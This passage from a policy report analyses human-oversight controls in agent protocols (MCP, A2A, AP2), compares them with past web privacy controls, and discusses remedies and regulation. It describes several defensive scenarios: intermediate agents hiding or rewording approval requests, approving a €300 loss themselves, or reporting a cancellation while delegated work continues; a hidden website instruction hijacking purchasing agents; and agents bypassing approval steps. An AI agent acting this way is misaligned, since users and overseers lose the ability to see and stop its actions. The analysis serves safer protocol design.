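| A host MUST show the user a tool's inputs before running it | The sponsor can exclude this, because it concerns what the host displays |
| A host MAY keep a log of tool calls | The proposal needs no test |

The tests exclude displays for a sound technical reason. They examine the messages that programs exchange, and a host sends the same message whether or not it showed the user anything. Somebody could test a particular host by operating its interface, but that would be a different kind of test and take more work. An SDK could therefore earn a perfect score even if the applications built on it never consult a user.

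The rule also applies only to new proposals, so nobody has to write tests for older recommendations such as approval of tool calls, though volunteers may.

### Tighter rules for optional authorisation

Authorisation, in which a server checks that an application has permission to act for a user, has fared better. MCP uses a common web standard called OAuth. The user signs in with an authorisation service, and the application receives a token, a digital pass that can limit what the application is allowed to do.

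Authorisation is still optional in MCP, and Jaiswal notes that many early servers ran on users' own computers without it. But the July 2026 release tightened the rules for developers who adopt it. An MCP client may deal with many servers and several authorisation services, so an attacker can try to trick it into sending one service's credentials to another. Clients must now check which service sent a reply before they continue, and keep each service's credentials separate. The maintainers expect a later version to require clients to reject replies that don't identify the service.

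The release also includes an optional extension that lets a company's administrators decide centrally which servers employees can connect to. Jaiswal writes that the extension was a direct response to organisations that couldn't adopt MCP without such control. No comparable group of customers asked for sampling's approval step. Companies that run servers also want authorisation because it protects their data, and they can enforce it without relying on the host by refusing any request that lacks a valid token.

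## Oversight provisions in A2A and agent payment protocols

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one AI agent hand a task to another, often at a different company. As with MCP, developers have to control who can call an agent, but they decide for themselves when the agent asks a person for approval. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which covers purchases by agents, is stricter and requires merchants to check a signed record of what the user authorised before completing a sale.

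A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and joined the Agentic AI Foundation that August, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

### How a task moves through A2A

A company that offers an agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent or application, called the client, reads the card and sends a message describing the work. The receiving agent can answer immediately, which leaves no task to follow or cancel, or it can open a task. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives a task these main states:

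| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| Working | The agent is carrying it out |
| Input required | The agent has paused to ask for information |
| Auth required | The agent has paused because it needs permission or a credential |
| Completed, failed, canceled or rejected | The task is over and accepts no more messages |

An agent booking a flight might pause for input, such as which airport the user prefers. It might pause for authorisation because it needs an access token, or because its developer wants a person to approve a destructive action. The client can then supply what the agent needs, ask somebody else, negotiate or refuse.

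A task can pause for authorisation and resume without anyone consulting a person. MuleSoft, for example, documents a gateway that returns an authorisation-required state when a request lacks a second access token, which software could supply by itself.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A also doesn't define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY builds identity software for agents, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this gap. Under a working draft of the A2A specification, developers must not assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task.

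### What developers must, should and may do

| Control | Strength in A2A |
|---|---|
| Check every caller's credentials and access rights | MUST |
| Encrypt traffic in production | MUST |
| Pause the task and explain the request when asking the client for authorisation | MUST |
| Verify at least one signature before trusting an agent card | SHOULD |
| Keep audit trails for sensitive operations | SHOULD |
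| Sign an agent card | MAY |
| Consider the attempted action when deciding what a caller is allowed to do | MAY |

The third requirement applies only to agents that choose to ask the client. The A2A Protocol specification mentions human approval before a destructive action as an example, but has no rule about when an agent must get it. A developer can therefore follow every MUST requirement and still build an agent that deletes a customer's files without asking anyone.

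An auditor couldn't rely on the task's message history. The agent decides which messages to keep, and a client that loses its connection can miss updates. The specification warns developers not to rely on messages to deliver critical information. An auditor would need the operator's own logs, which the specification only recommends keeping.

Signatures on agent cards have a similar weakness. To sign a card, the publisher puts its contents into a standard form and computes a signature with a private key. A client puts the card it receives into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key, so it can detect an altered card. But an attacker who can replace the card can also remove the signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards won't detect the removal. Because signing is optional, a client that rejects unsigned cards can't use any agent whose developer chose not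 to sign.

The signature may also include the address of the key that verifies it, so a client has to confirm that the key belongs to the company it expects. Even then, a valid signature shows only who published the card. A company can sign a false description of its own agent, just as an MCP developer can mislabel a tool.

### One task, three agents

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a hotel booking to a cheaper room. The assistant passes the job to a travel agency's agent, which passes it to the hotel's agent.

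1. The assistant reads the travel agent's card, sends the request and receives a task identifier.
2. The travel agent opens a separate task with the hotel's agent. It doesn't have to tell the assistant that it has done so.
3. The hotel's agent finds that the change would forfeit a €300 deposit. Its developer has told it to ask first, so it pauses for authorisation.
4. The travel agent can pause its own task and pass the question up, or it can approve the loss itself.
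5. If the travel agent and the assistant both pass the question up, the user finally sees it. Either agent could have reworded it or left out the amount.

| Agent | What the user can see | How the user can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Its task state and messages, if the application shows them | Ask it to cancel |
| Travel agency's agent | Whatever the assistant reports | Rely on the assistant to ask it to cancel |
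| Hotel's agent | Whatever gets through both other agents, which may be nothing | Rely on both other agents to pass the request on |

Cancellation can fail even at the first agent, because A2A only requires an agent to attempt it. The rules for cancelling don't mention tasks that the agent has handed on, so the assistant could report its own task as cancelled while the hotel's agent carries on. Each handoff adds another point where the cancellation request can be lost, as with signatures on telephone calls.

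The user can't easily bypass the assistant to check on a task. Every A2A agent must restrict callers to the tasks they have permission to see. This stops strangers from reading a hotel guest's bookings, but it also stops the guest from looking up the task with the hotel unless the hotel has given the guest access.

Software between the agents also has trouble enforcing limits, because an A2A request has no field that names the skill or action the client wants. The receiving agent has to infer it from ordinary text. An MCP call does name its tool, so a gateway can block "delete" and allow "search". AGNTCY proposes that A2A clients declare the action they intend, and that a declaration can only narrow what they are allowed to do. It also proposes a standard permission tied to a single task, and a link between its own approval rules and A2A's pause. In August 2026 it listed all three as still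 to be built.

### Why A2A keeps agents' workings hidden

A client receives the claims on an agent's card, the task's identifier and the states the task passes through. It doesn't receive information about the agent's model, tools, memory or plans. A2A's designers call this "opaque execution" and made it a guiding principle so that companies could cooperate without sharing how their agents work. The hotel in the example can keep its pricing rules secret and change its model without telling the travel agency.

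In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree that this independence attracts companies, but argue that it also makes it harder to find faults, verify results and decide who is liable. They argue that companies will need better audit trails than A2A guarantees.

Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, used A2A to connect three specialist agents to their assistant. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking or enough information about sources for someone else to check an answer. The engineers would still choose A2A.

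A company can keep its agent's plans private and still disclose the agent's actions. For example, a hotel could report that it cancelled a booking and kept €300 without revealing anything about the AI model behind its agent. A standard record of such actions would give users much of what they need, but it would also show each company more of its partners' business, and the company that wrote the record could falsify it.

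### Five protocols compared

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, compared five protocols as they stood in June 2026. They wanted to know whether a group of agents could use them to make decisions together under agreed rules, and looked for six functions:

- **Membership:** rules for admitting agents, removing them and assigning roles
- **Deliberation:** a structured way to make and challenge arguments
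- **Voting:** a way to combine preferences into a decision
- **Dissent:** a guarantee that the record keeps minority views
- **Human escalation:** conditions and a mechanism for sending a decision to a person
- **Audit:** a tamper-evident log from which somebody can reconstruct the decision

They rated each function as supported, partial or absent. No protocol fully supported any of them, and voting and dissent were absent everywhere. The other ratings were:

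| Protocol | Main purpose | Membership | Deliberation | Human escalation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| A2A | Handing over tasks | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Structured messages and negotiation | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
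| ERC-8004 | Identity and reputation records on the Ethereum blockchain | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial |

The ratings for human escalation look too harsh. The paper defines "partial" as covering part of a function, which seems to fit A2A's pause for authorisation, since it provides a mechanism for reaching a person but no conditions for using it. The paper doesn't discuss this pause, and it dismisses elicitation, MCP's way of putting a server's question to the user, as a request for input.

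Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that the protocols change quickly, that a "partial" rating is a matter of judgement, and that their six functions come from Western ideas about organisations. They also acknowledge that they rated what each specification contains, not what developers can build with it. Amazon's agent platform, for example, has audit logs and access rules that A2A lacks.

The criteria also suit some uses better than others. Five agents jointly deciding whether a system complies with the law might need a vote and a record of dissent. A person who asks an agent to change a hotel booking needs escalation and an audit trail, but not a vote or a record of dissent.

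The researchers note that A2A's extension mechanism could carry all six functions, but they found no proposal to add any. A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), an experiment begun that May, comes close to one of them because it covers authorisation during a task.

### How AP2 records a user's authorisation

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker because a language model controls it. The user therefore gives approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model.

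The approval produces two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows payment firms what it may pay. If the user is present, they see the exact order and sign for it. Otherwise they can sign limits in advance. Suppose an office manager wants printer toner once the price falls to €80:

1. The agent drafts the limits, and the manager reads and signs them on the trusted surface. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
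2. The price drops to €74. The merchant sends the agent a signed description of the order.
3. The agent signs a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate for that order. They include a code computed from its contents, which would no longer match if anybody changed the order.
4. The firm that holds the manager's card details checks the Payment Mandate against the limits and releases a payment credential.
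5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the order and the limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this order.
6. The merchant and the processor return receipts, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

If the order came to €95, the card firm and the merchant would both have to refuse it. AP2 makes these checks MUST requirements and requires ordinary code to perform them, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. It therefore fails closed at two points. Unlike an MCP server, the merchant also receives evidence of the user's approval.

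Parts of the design still rely on trust. An agent must not reuse signed limits for a second order unless the first was rejected, but a merchant that sees only its own order can't tell whether the agent has already used those limits elsewhere. The card firm might be able to. Companies can also accept a mandate because it comes from an agent provider on a trusted list, without checking the user's signature. And people may sign mandates as carelessly as they approve other requests from agents.

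AP2 leaves delegation between shopping agents for later, so it doesn't yet cover a purchase that passes through a chain of agents like the one in the hotel example.

### Who pays when there is no mandate

AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss when a payment is disputed. A merchant that completes an order without a valid mandate breaks the protocol's rules, but the specification sets no penalty and leaves the details of dispute resolution to others. Its FAQ describes mandates as evidence to help payment networks "establish accountability and liability principles". Who bears the loss therefore depends on the network's rules, the parties' contracts and the law.

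*Protocol Deep Dive*, a summary of an earlier version of AP2, describes an illustrative table of who might be liable in cases such as account takeover, undelivered goods and an agent choosing the wrong product. The table had separate entries for mistakes the user had and hadn't approved. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* describes liability as unclear when an agent starts the payment, and notes that existing US payment and fraud rules weren't designed for this.

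If payment networks made merchants pay for disputed orders that lacked a mandate, merchants would have a good reason to collect and check mandates. PayPal presents stronger protection in disputes as one of AP2's benefits for merchants. Do Not Track lacked such an incentive, since a website that honoured the request gave up revenue and got nothing in return.

A merchant that wants mandates might still accept orders without them. Suppose a shop buys an item for €40, sells it for €50, and loses both the item and the payment whenever a customer wins a dispute. It earns €10 on a good order and loses €40 on a bad one, so it breaks even when 20% of orders without mandates end in a lost dispute. Below that rate, turning those orders away would cost it money. Dispute fees would lower the break-even rate, and a larger profit margin would raise it.

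The card firm's check therefore matters, because a shop can't collect the money if the firm refuses to release a payment credential. However, this works only for payments made through AP2. An agent that types a saved card number into an ordinary checkout page avoids both checks.

### What companies have deployed

There is little evidence of actual use for either protocol. Rijo (2026) reported in November, in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. Some products also lag behind the current specification, and Vectara's *A2A Protocol* still describes agent cards in the older 0.3 format. Neither source shows how often agents pause for a person's approval, or whether operators keep the recommended audit trails.

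There is less evidence of how AP2 works in practice. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, in April 2026. That July, Lumar, which rates websites on their readiness for AI agents, classed AP2 as in "early pilots". Lumar found long lists of partners but no verified production deployment by an outside company and no independent measurements. PayPal likewise describes how AP2 "could" work in its systems.

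At that point, nobody had independently measured how often merchants verify mandates or whether mandates change the outcome of disputes. Once merchants accept AP2 orders, researchers could measure verification by sending orders with missing, expired or altered mandates and counting how many go through.

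## What separates the controls that held from those that failed

A merchant that ignores an AP2 mandate risks losing the sale or a later dispute, whereas websites lost nothing by ignoring Do Not Track. The table compares the ten cases on what a party loses by ignoring the control, and on five other points. The column "Who can drop it" covers anyone who can keep the control from working by omitting, deleting or bypassing it.

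| Control | Who pays | Who benefits | Can outsiders check it? | Default | Who can drop it | What happens to a party that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P policies | Websites | Their visitors | Only the format | No policy | Websites | Internet Explorer blocks its third-party cookies, unless it sends a false policy |
| Do Not Track | Advertisers and websites | Web users | No | Off in most browsers | Browser makers, websites and server software | Nothing |
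| Global Privacy Control | Companies that sell or share data | Web users | Partly, by watching data transfers | Off or missing in most browsers | Browser makers and websites | Fines and court or agency orders in some US states |
| robots.txt | Crawler operators | Websites | Partly, from server logs | Crawling allowed | Crawler operators | The website may block the crawler |
| Signed caller identity | Telephone companies | People who receive calls | Partly, by tracing calls | Required on US internet-based networks | Any relay company with older equipment | Usually nothing, if older equipment lost the signature |
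| Monitoring access in TLS 1.3 | Vendors, and users who lose privacy | Banks and their regulators | Partly, if the operator gives notice | Absent | The IETF and vendors | Nothing |
| MCP tool labels | Server developers | Users | Only with the source code | Missing labels count as risky | Server developers and hosts | Nothing |
| MCP approval of tool calls | Host makers, and users who answer prompts | Users | Only by inspecting or operating the host | No approval in most open-source hosts | Host makers and users | Nothing |
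| MCP Sampling review | Host makers | Users | Not from the messages | Absent from most hosts | MCP's maintainers, hosts and servers | Nothing |
| AP2 mandates | Merchants and payment firms | Buyers, and merchants in disputes | Yes, merchants and card firms check signatures | Required | Anyone who pays outside AP2 | The card firm refuses to release a payment credential |

A2A's pause for authorisation would look much like the row on MCP approval, because each developer decides whether to use it.

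None of these controls held everywhere. The two that came closest are robots.txt, in the years when search engines ran most of the important crawlers, and Global Privacy Control (GPC) in California. In both cases, outsiders could see at least some violations, and violators could face consequences. AP2 is designed to have the same features, but nobody has measured how it works in practice. In most of the other cases, the people who benefit from a control cannot see whether anyone honours it, and the companies it burdens can drop it without asking them.

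### Coordination and cooperation

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a coordination problem. Drivers gain by keeping to the same side as everyone else, so the rule needs little policing. Gahnberg gives the Internet Protocol as an example of such a problem, since each new user makes it more valuable and a company that departs from it mainly hurts itself.

In a cooperation problem, which he calls collaboration, at least one party gains by defecting, or breaking the rule. A standard for this kind of problem needs a way to detect and penalize defectors. The penalty can be lost income instead of a fine. Companies that meet Fairtrade standards can charge more for their coffee, but only because a label lets shoppers tell them apart from companies that don't.

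Most specifications contain rules for both coordination problems, such as the format of messages in MCP, and cooperation problems, such as MCP's rule about asking the user for approval.

Do Not Track shows how outside pressure can change the problem. Suppose two advertising networks compete, and a strict law arrives only if both track users. The figures below are invented yearly profits for one network.

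| | Rival honours the request | Rival tracks |
|---|---|---|
| This network honours the request | $8 million | $5 million |
| This network tracks, and Congress is ready to pass a strict law | $11 million | $6 million |
| This network tracks, and Congress is not | $11 million | $10 million |

If Congress is ready to act, the two networks earn more by both honouring the request ($8 million each) than by both tracking ($6 million each). But each earns more by tracking, whatever the other does, so they need a shared rule and a way to enforce it. If Congress is not ready, they earn more by both tracking than by both honouring the request, so they no longer have a reason to want a rule. Web users bear the harm but have no move in this game. This matches Narayanan's account of why advertisers negotiated while a law seemed likely and lost interest once it no longer did.

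While search engines ran most of the important crawlers, getting crawlers to follow robots.txt was close to a coordination problem, because search engines and websites had similar interests. The file and its rules stayed the same, but it became a cooperation problem when AI companies wanted text for training and could gain by ignoring the file.

### When compliance pays

Gahnberg treats defection as a calculation of costs and benefits. Put simply, a party honours a control when

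own benefit + (chance of detection × penalty) > cost of honouring it

Suppose a company would lose $100,000 a year by honouring an opt-out, would gain nothing from doing so, and faces a $1.2 million penalty if a regulator catches it ignoring the opt-out.

| Yearly chance of detection | Expected penalty | Cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $24,000 | $100,000 | Ignore the opt-out |
| 10% | $120,000 | $100,000 | Honour it |

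The break-even point is a detection rate of about 8.3%. A regulator that caught only 2% of violators would need a penalty of more than $5 million to have the same effect. Without a larger penalty, a 2% detection rate would still be enough if the company gained more than $76,000 from complying, perhaps from customers who value privacy.

This helps explain why it matters whether outsiders can check a control. GPC made violations easy to detect. Gahnberg describes how California's investigators used ordinary browser extensions to compare a website's data transfers with the signal on and off. An equivalent test for Do Not Track would have needed access to advertisers' databases.

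The calculation changes when a company can pretend to comply. Internet Explorer accepted third-party cookies from any website whose P3P policy looked acceptable. Suppose those cookies were worth $200,000 to a company, and good privacy practices would cost it $100,000. With a 2% chance of a $1.2 million penalty for lying, the choices were:

- **Send no policy:** $0
- **Adopt good practices and declare them truthfully:** $200,000 − $100,000 = $100,000
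- **Keep bad practices and send a false policy:** $200,000 − $24,000 = $176,000

If the cookies were worth $400,000 instead, the honest company would make $300,000 and the dishonest one $376,000. The larger reward would attract more companies to the standard, but a company would still make $76,000 more by lying. Only a higher expected penalty or cheaper compliance can close that gap. The example shows why Cranor warns that a standard with a real reward for adoption will also need enforcement.

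Enforcement of GPC only loosely fits the simple condition. The nine privacy penalties listed under Global Privacy Control averaged about $1.5 million, and regulators imposed roughly two a year. If 1,000 companies were breaking the rules, each would expect to pay only about $3,200 a year in fines. Yet nearly half of the websites that researchers could test recorded the opt-out. Some companies may find compliance cheap, and others may fear legal fees, bad publicity or an order to test their websites every quarter. Companies may also overestimate their chance of being caught.

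The condition also assumes that somebody made a decision about the control. Many website administrators copied P3P codes from a help page, and small hosting companies probably got QUIC's spin bit with their server software. The official MCP SDKs left out mandatory clauses about as often as optional ones. When people never consider a control, the result depends on whoever wrote the code they use, so penalties will work mainly if they apply to that person.

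### Rival explanations

Four explanations recur across the cases: unclear meaning, poor usability, misaligned incentives and the absence of a law.

Unclear meaning explains much of what went wrong in the Do Not Track talks, but little about the other failures. P3P had a fixed vocabulary, but websites filled it in falsely. MCP's read-only label is clear enough, but developers often leave it out. Conversely, search engines followed robots.txt for decades before anyone published a formal standard. Gahnberg suggests that ambiguity plays a more modest role, as an excuse that companies can use if they already want to defect.

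A control that people can understand may bring honest companies more business. Cranor's group invited 89 people to shop with their own credit cards through a search engine that sometimes showed a simple privacy rating beside each shop. The researchers had arranged for the shops with the best privacy policies to charge the most. Most people bought from the cheapest shop when they saw no ratings, but a significant number paid extra for privacy when the ratings appeared, especially when buying something sensitive.

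Usability alone doesn't explain why controls fail, though. Do Not Track took one setting, and many people turned it on, but websites ignored it, and better design would not have changed that. Usability matters more for controls that depend on a person's continuing attention, such as approval prompts. Cranor also reports a test of nine tools for limiting targeted advertising, in which many users believed that a tool was blocking it when it was not, which can be worse than knowing they have no control.

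The absence of a law is a good explanation for the failure of Do Not Track, but a poor one for what happened to other controls. Search engines honoured robots.txt without a general legal duty because they had their own reasons to. US telephone companies have a legal duty to sign calls on their internet-based networks, yet many calls still arrive unsigned. A relay company that loses a signature on older equipment faces an expected penalty close to zero, despite the statute. Most of the US government websites that researchers reached in 2006 had no P3P policy, although Congress had required machine-readable privacy policies.

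A law therefore works when it applies to the party that can drop the control and somebody is willing to enforce it. California met both conditions with GPC. The first head of its privacy agency, Ashkan Soltani, had helped develop the signal. In Europe, data protection authorities followed the Do Not Track talks and commented on drafts, but Gahnberg thinks they were unlikely to issue guidance on enforcing a specification still at an early stage. Advertisers had little reason to help finish the specification.

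Misaligned incentives fit the most cases, including both awkward ones. But the explanation can become empty if it covers anything a company does. It is useful only when it predicts something, such as that AI companies would comply with robots.txt less reliably than search engines did, or that sites would publish false policies if a browser filter rewarded any plausible one. Incentives also do not explain accidental failures, which are common in MCP's young software.

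### Remedies for agent protocols

For agents, the simplest place to start is the host's default. The calculations under Human approval of tool calls in MCP showed that most destructive calls would need approval if hosts required it for every tool not labeled safe. This rule needs no protocol changes or cooperation from servers.

The drawback is more approval fatigue, and an approval given by reflex no longer shows that anyone took responsibility. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, compares this fatigue to a known attack on login systems, in which an attacker who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop.

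The post mentions "flight plans" as one answer. The user approves a set of actions in advance, and the agent can then carry them out without asking again. The user would read one plan carefully instead of skimming thirty separate requests. The plan would have to be specific, because a plan to "tidy the customer records" would permit nearly anything. The agent would also have to stop when it reached something the plan did not cover, which would frustrate people who had left it to work alone.

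Failing closed is more reliable than prompting, but the first server developers to adopt it would lose users to rivals whose servers delete without asking. This is partly a coordination problem, so an agreed switchover date could help, as the domain name industry's flag day did. After that date, hosts would relay servers' questions to users, and servers would refuse destructive calls until they received an answer. Some old hosts would break, and people who run unattended workflows would need another way to give permission in advance.

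Conformance tests take little effort by comparison, but they can check only what the specification requires. MCP has no rule that a server must confirm a deletion, so its maintainers would first have to write one. A test could then connect to a server as a client that cannot relay questions, request a deletion, and pass the server only if it refuses. Volunteers would have to write and maintain such tests, and small SDK teams would have to find time to pass them. The SDKs did not implement many of the mandatory clauses, so changing a SHOULD to a MUST might achieve little without a test. Tests of messages also can't show whether a host consulted the user.

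**Proof of approval** would give the server something to check. AP2 already does this for payments, and a similar scheme for tool calls might work as follows:

1. The host shows the user the tool and its exact inputs on a screen that the model does not control.
2. If the user approves, the host signs a record that contains a code computed from those inputs and an expiry time.
3. The server checks the signature, computes the code again from the call it received, and refuses if the two codes differ or if somebody has used the record before.

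If the user approved deleting a test database and the model then tried to delete the customer database, the codes would not match. The scheme would also leave evidence for an auditor. Developers would have to manage signing keys, and servers would accumulate records of what each person approved and when, which raises the same privacy problem as logging everything an agent does. A careless host maker could still sign without asking anyone, but host makers would have more reason to be careful if payment for damage depended on the record.

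The scheme would fail altogether if the agent logged in as the user. According to the NIST post, people commonly give agents their passwords, and a service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person. It would then have no reason to ask for a record of approval. The post therefore recommends that each agent have its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that runs it. It adds that for consumers the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or they will keep sharing passwords.

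**Requirements set by large buyers or platforms** can give developers a financial reason to build oversight features without a new law. Suppose approval records cost a server developer $100,000 to build, and a bank will sign a contract worth $300,000 in profit only if the server checks them. The developer then has enough reason to build them even without a regulator. Something similar has already happened with authorisation in MCP, which gained central control over server connections partly because some organisations could not adopt it otherwise.

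Governments can also use their buying power. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists procurement requirements among the tools of a government's "power of the purse", which creates incentives rather than legal duties. A public registry of MCP servers could also refuse to list tools without labels. But to avoid repeating Internet Explorer's mistake of rewarding labels without checking them, a platform would have to test at least a sample of the tools, which costs money. Large buyers also protect themselves first, so a household that installs the consumer version of a product may not get the controls that a bank demanded.

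### Would strict rules slow adoption or protect large companies?

MCP's maintainers kept risk labels optional so that publishing a server would stay easy, and that ease probably helped the protocol spread. A developer who wants to share a small weather tool may give up if the rules require signing keys, an audit log and a test report. If many do, a stricter standard could protect only the few people who use it, while everyone else turns to something looser.

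However, a strict rule does not always have this effect. Banks warned that TLS 1.3 might spread slowly without a way to monitor traffic, but it was widely used by 2026. MCP tightened its authorisation rules after developers had adopted it. AP2 is strict and has little verified use, but it is too new to count as evidence either way.

The objection about large companies is stronger, because much of the compliance cost is fixed. If tests, keys and audits cost $50,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million and 0.005% for one that earns $1 billion. Whoever runs the tests or the registry also gains power over rivals. Chan warns in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that a company could build systems that keep out unwanted bots and secretly exempt some agents. It could also design identity systems that work only with its own products.

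California dealt with fixed costs by exempting most small companies from its privacy law. A similar exemption makes less sense for agents, since a hobbyist's server can delete a database as thoroughly as a large company's server can. A better approach would be to apply strict rules only to a short list of actions, such as irreversible deletions, payments and messages sent in the user's name. A tool that only reports the weather would not have to follow them. Free, shared code for signing and testing would also lower the fixed costs. The objection about those costs would still apply, but to far fewer developers.

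### NIST's voluntary programme

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February 2026, describes three strands of work: helping industry develop agent standards and helping the US lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research on agents' security and identity. NIST says it is worried that people will not adopt agents they don't trust and that agents will not work together. The initiative leaves the writing of standards to industry.

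NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper published the same month, asked companies how to identify agents and what support they were seeing for MCP. The August blog post drew on their answers and acknowledged that there may be no standards yet for how, or how often, agents should consult people. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

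US agencies have moved faster on incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down and notifying the government. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The document defines a control incident partly as an agent's uninstructed action that compromises measures meant "to ensure human oversight", so the term covers an agent that gets around an approval step. However, the practices mainly address developers rather than the makers of ordinary hosts.

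Voluntary guidance can gain force later. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions. If they do, NIST's work could supply the definitions that buyers need. Until then, it adds no penalty for omitting a control and perhaps a small benefit for including one.

### The EU's oversight duty and its missing standards

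Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems have a legal duty to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits and interrupt them. The article also calls for providers to help those people avoid relying too much on the system, a problem close to approval fatigue.

The duty does not yet apply, because the EU amended the Act in 2026, the year it was due to take effect. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment moved the deadline for providers of stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and left the oversight obligation unchanged. Rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

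Late standards were one reason for the delay. Companies want to see the harmonised standards before they build, because following them brings a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

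The standard on human oversight is a draft. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN says it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. A companion draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging.

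To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they can publish a draft without the usual formal vote if national members approve it at the public comment stage. Unresolved comments would then go into the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Speed and openness conflict here, and the users whom an oversight standard should protect are among the least likely to follow a technical committee's work.

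The Commission also wants to change the whole standard-setting system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports a plan to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. The Commission would clarify when it can use "common specifications" if a standard is late, and would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions. In principle, this could give a specification written by an industry foundation some legal weight in Europe, and control of the text would then matter much more.

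*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment only bought the EU more time.

Even once it applies, Article 14 will cover only some agents. The high-risk list includes uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. A company that sells an agent for screening job applicants would have to provide effective oversight, whatever MCP recommends. The maker of a general assistant probably would not, even if the assistant deleted the wrong customer database. The duty falls on providers of AI systems, not on the people who write protocols, although providers may press those people for features that make compliance easier.

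### How much governments should do

Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks private companies will build most of what agents need. People prefer agents they can control, so companies have a commercial reason to offer limited permissions, previews of an agent's actions, and ways to undo them. He sees less reason for companies to guard against failures that spread across the economy, since few customers choose a product for that protection. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction on a supplier's website and hijack many companies' purchasing agents at once. US regulators standardised emergency halts in share trading only after the 1987 crash.

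The evidence on MCP supports part of this argument. Nearly all the closed-source applications that Yao and colleagues considered appeared to ask for approval by default, and their makers have reputations to protect. Most of the open-source applications and all the SDKs did not. An SDK maker sells to developers or gives the code away, so the person who sets the default may never hear that users want control. Chan himself expects business incentives to diverge from users' interests in some cases, such as default spending limits that are too high. He points to credit cards, where regulation made it easier for customers to dispute fraudulent charges.

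Chan recommends that governments mostly monitor for now. Consumer protection agencies could test new agents for user control, for example. If private systems were failing, governments could regulate, set up their own institutions, or bring companies together to write standards. Chan also warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems, and that people may avoid ones they suspect of surveillance.

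Some of the evidence he asks for on host defaults now exists. It justifies testing hosts and bringing their makers together with server developers, since each group has reason to wait for the other. The case for regulating all tool calls is weaker, because nobody has measured how often unapproved calls cause harm, and a rule that produced hundreds of prompts a day could leave users no safer.
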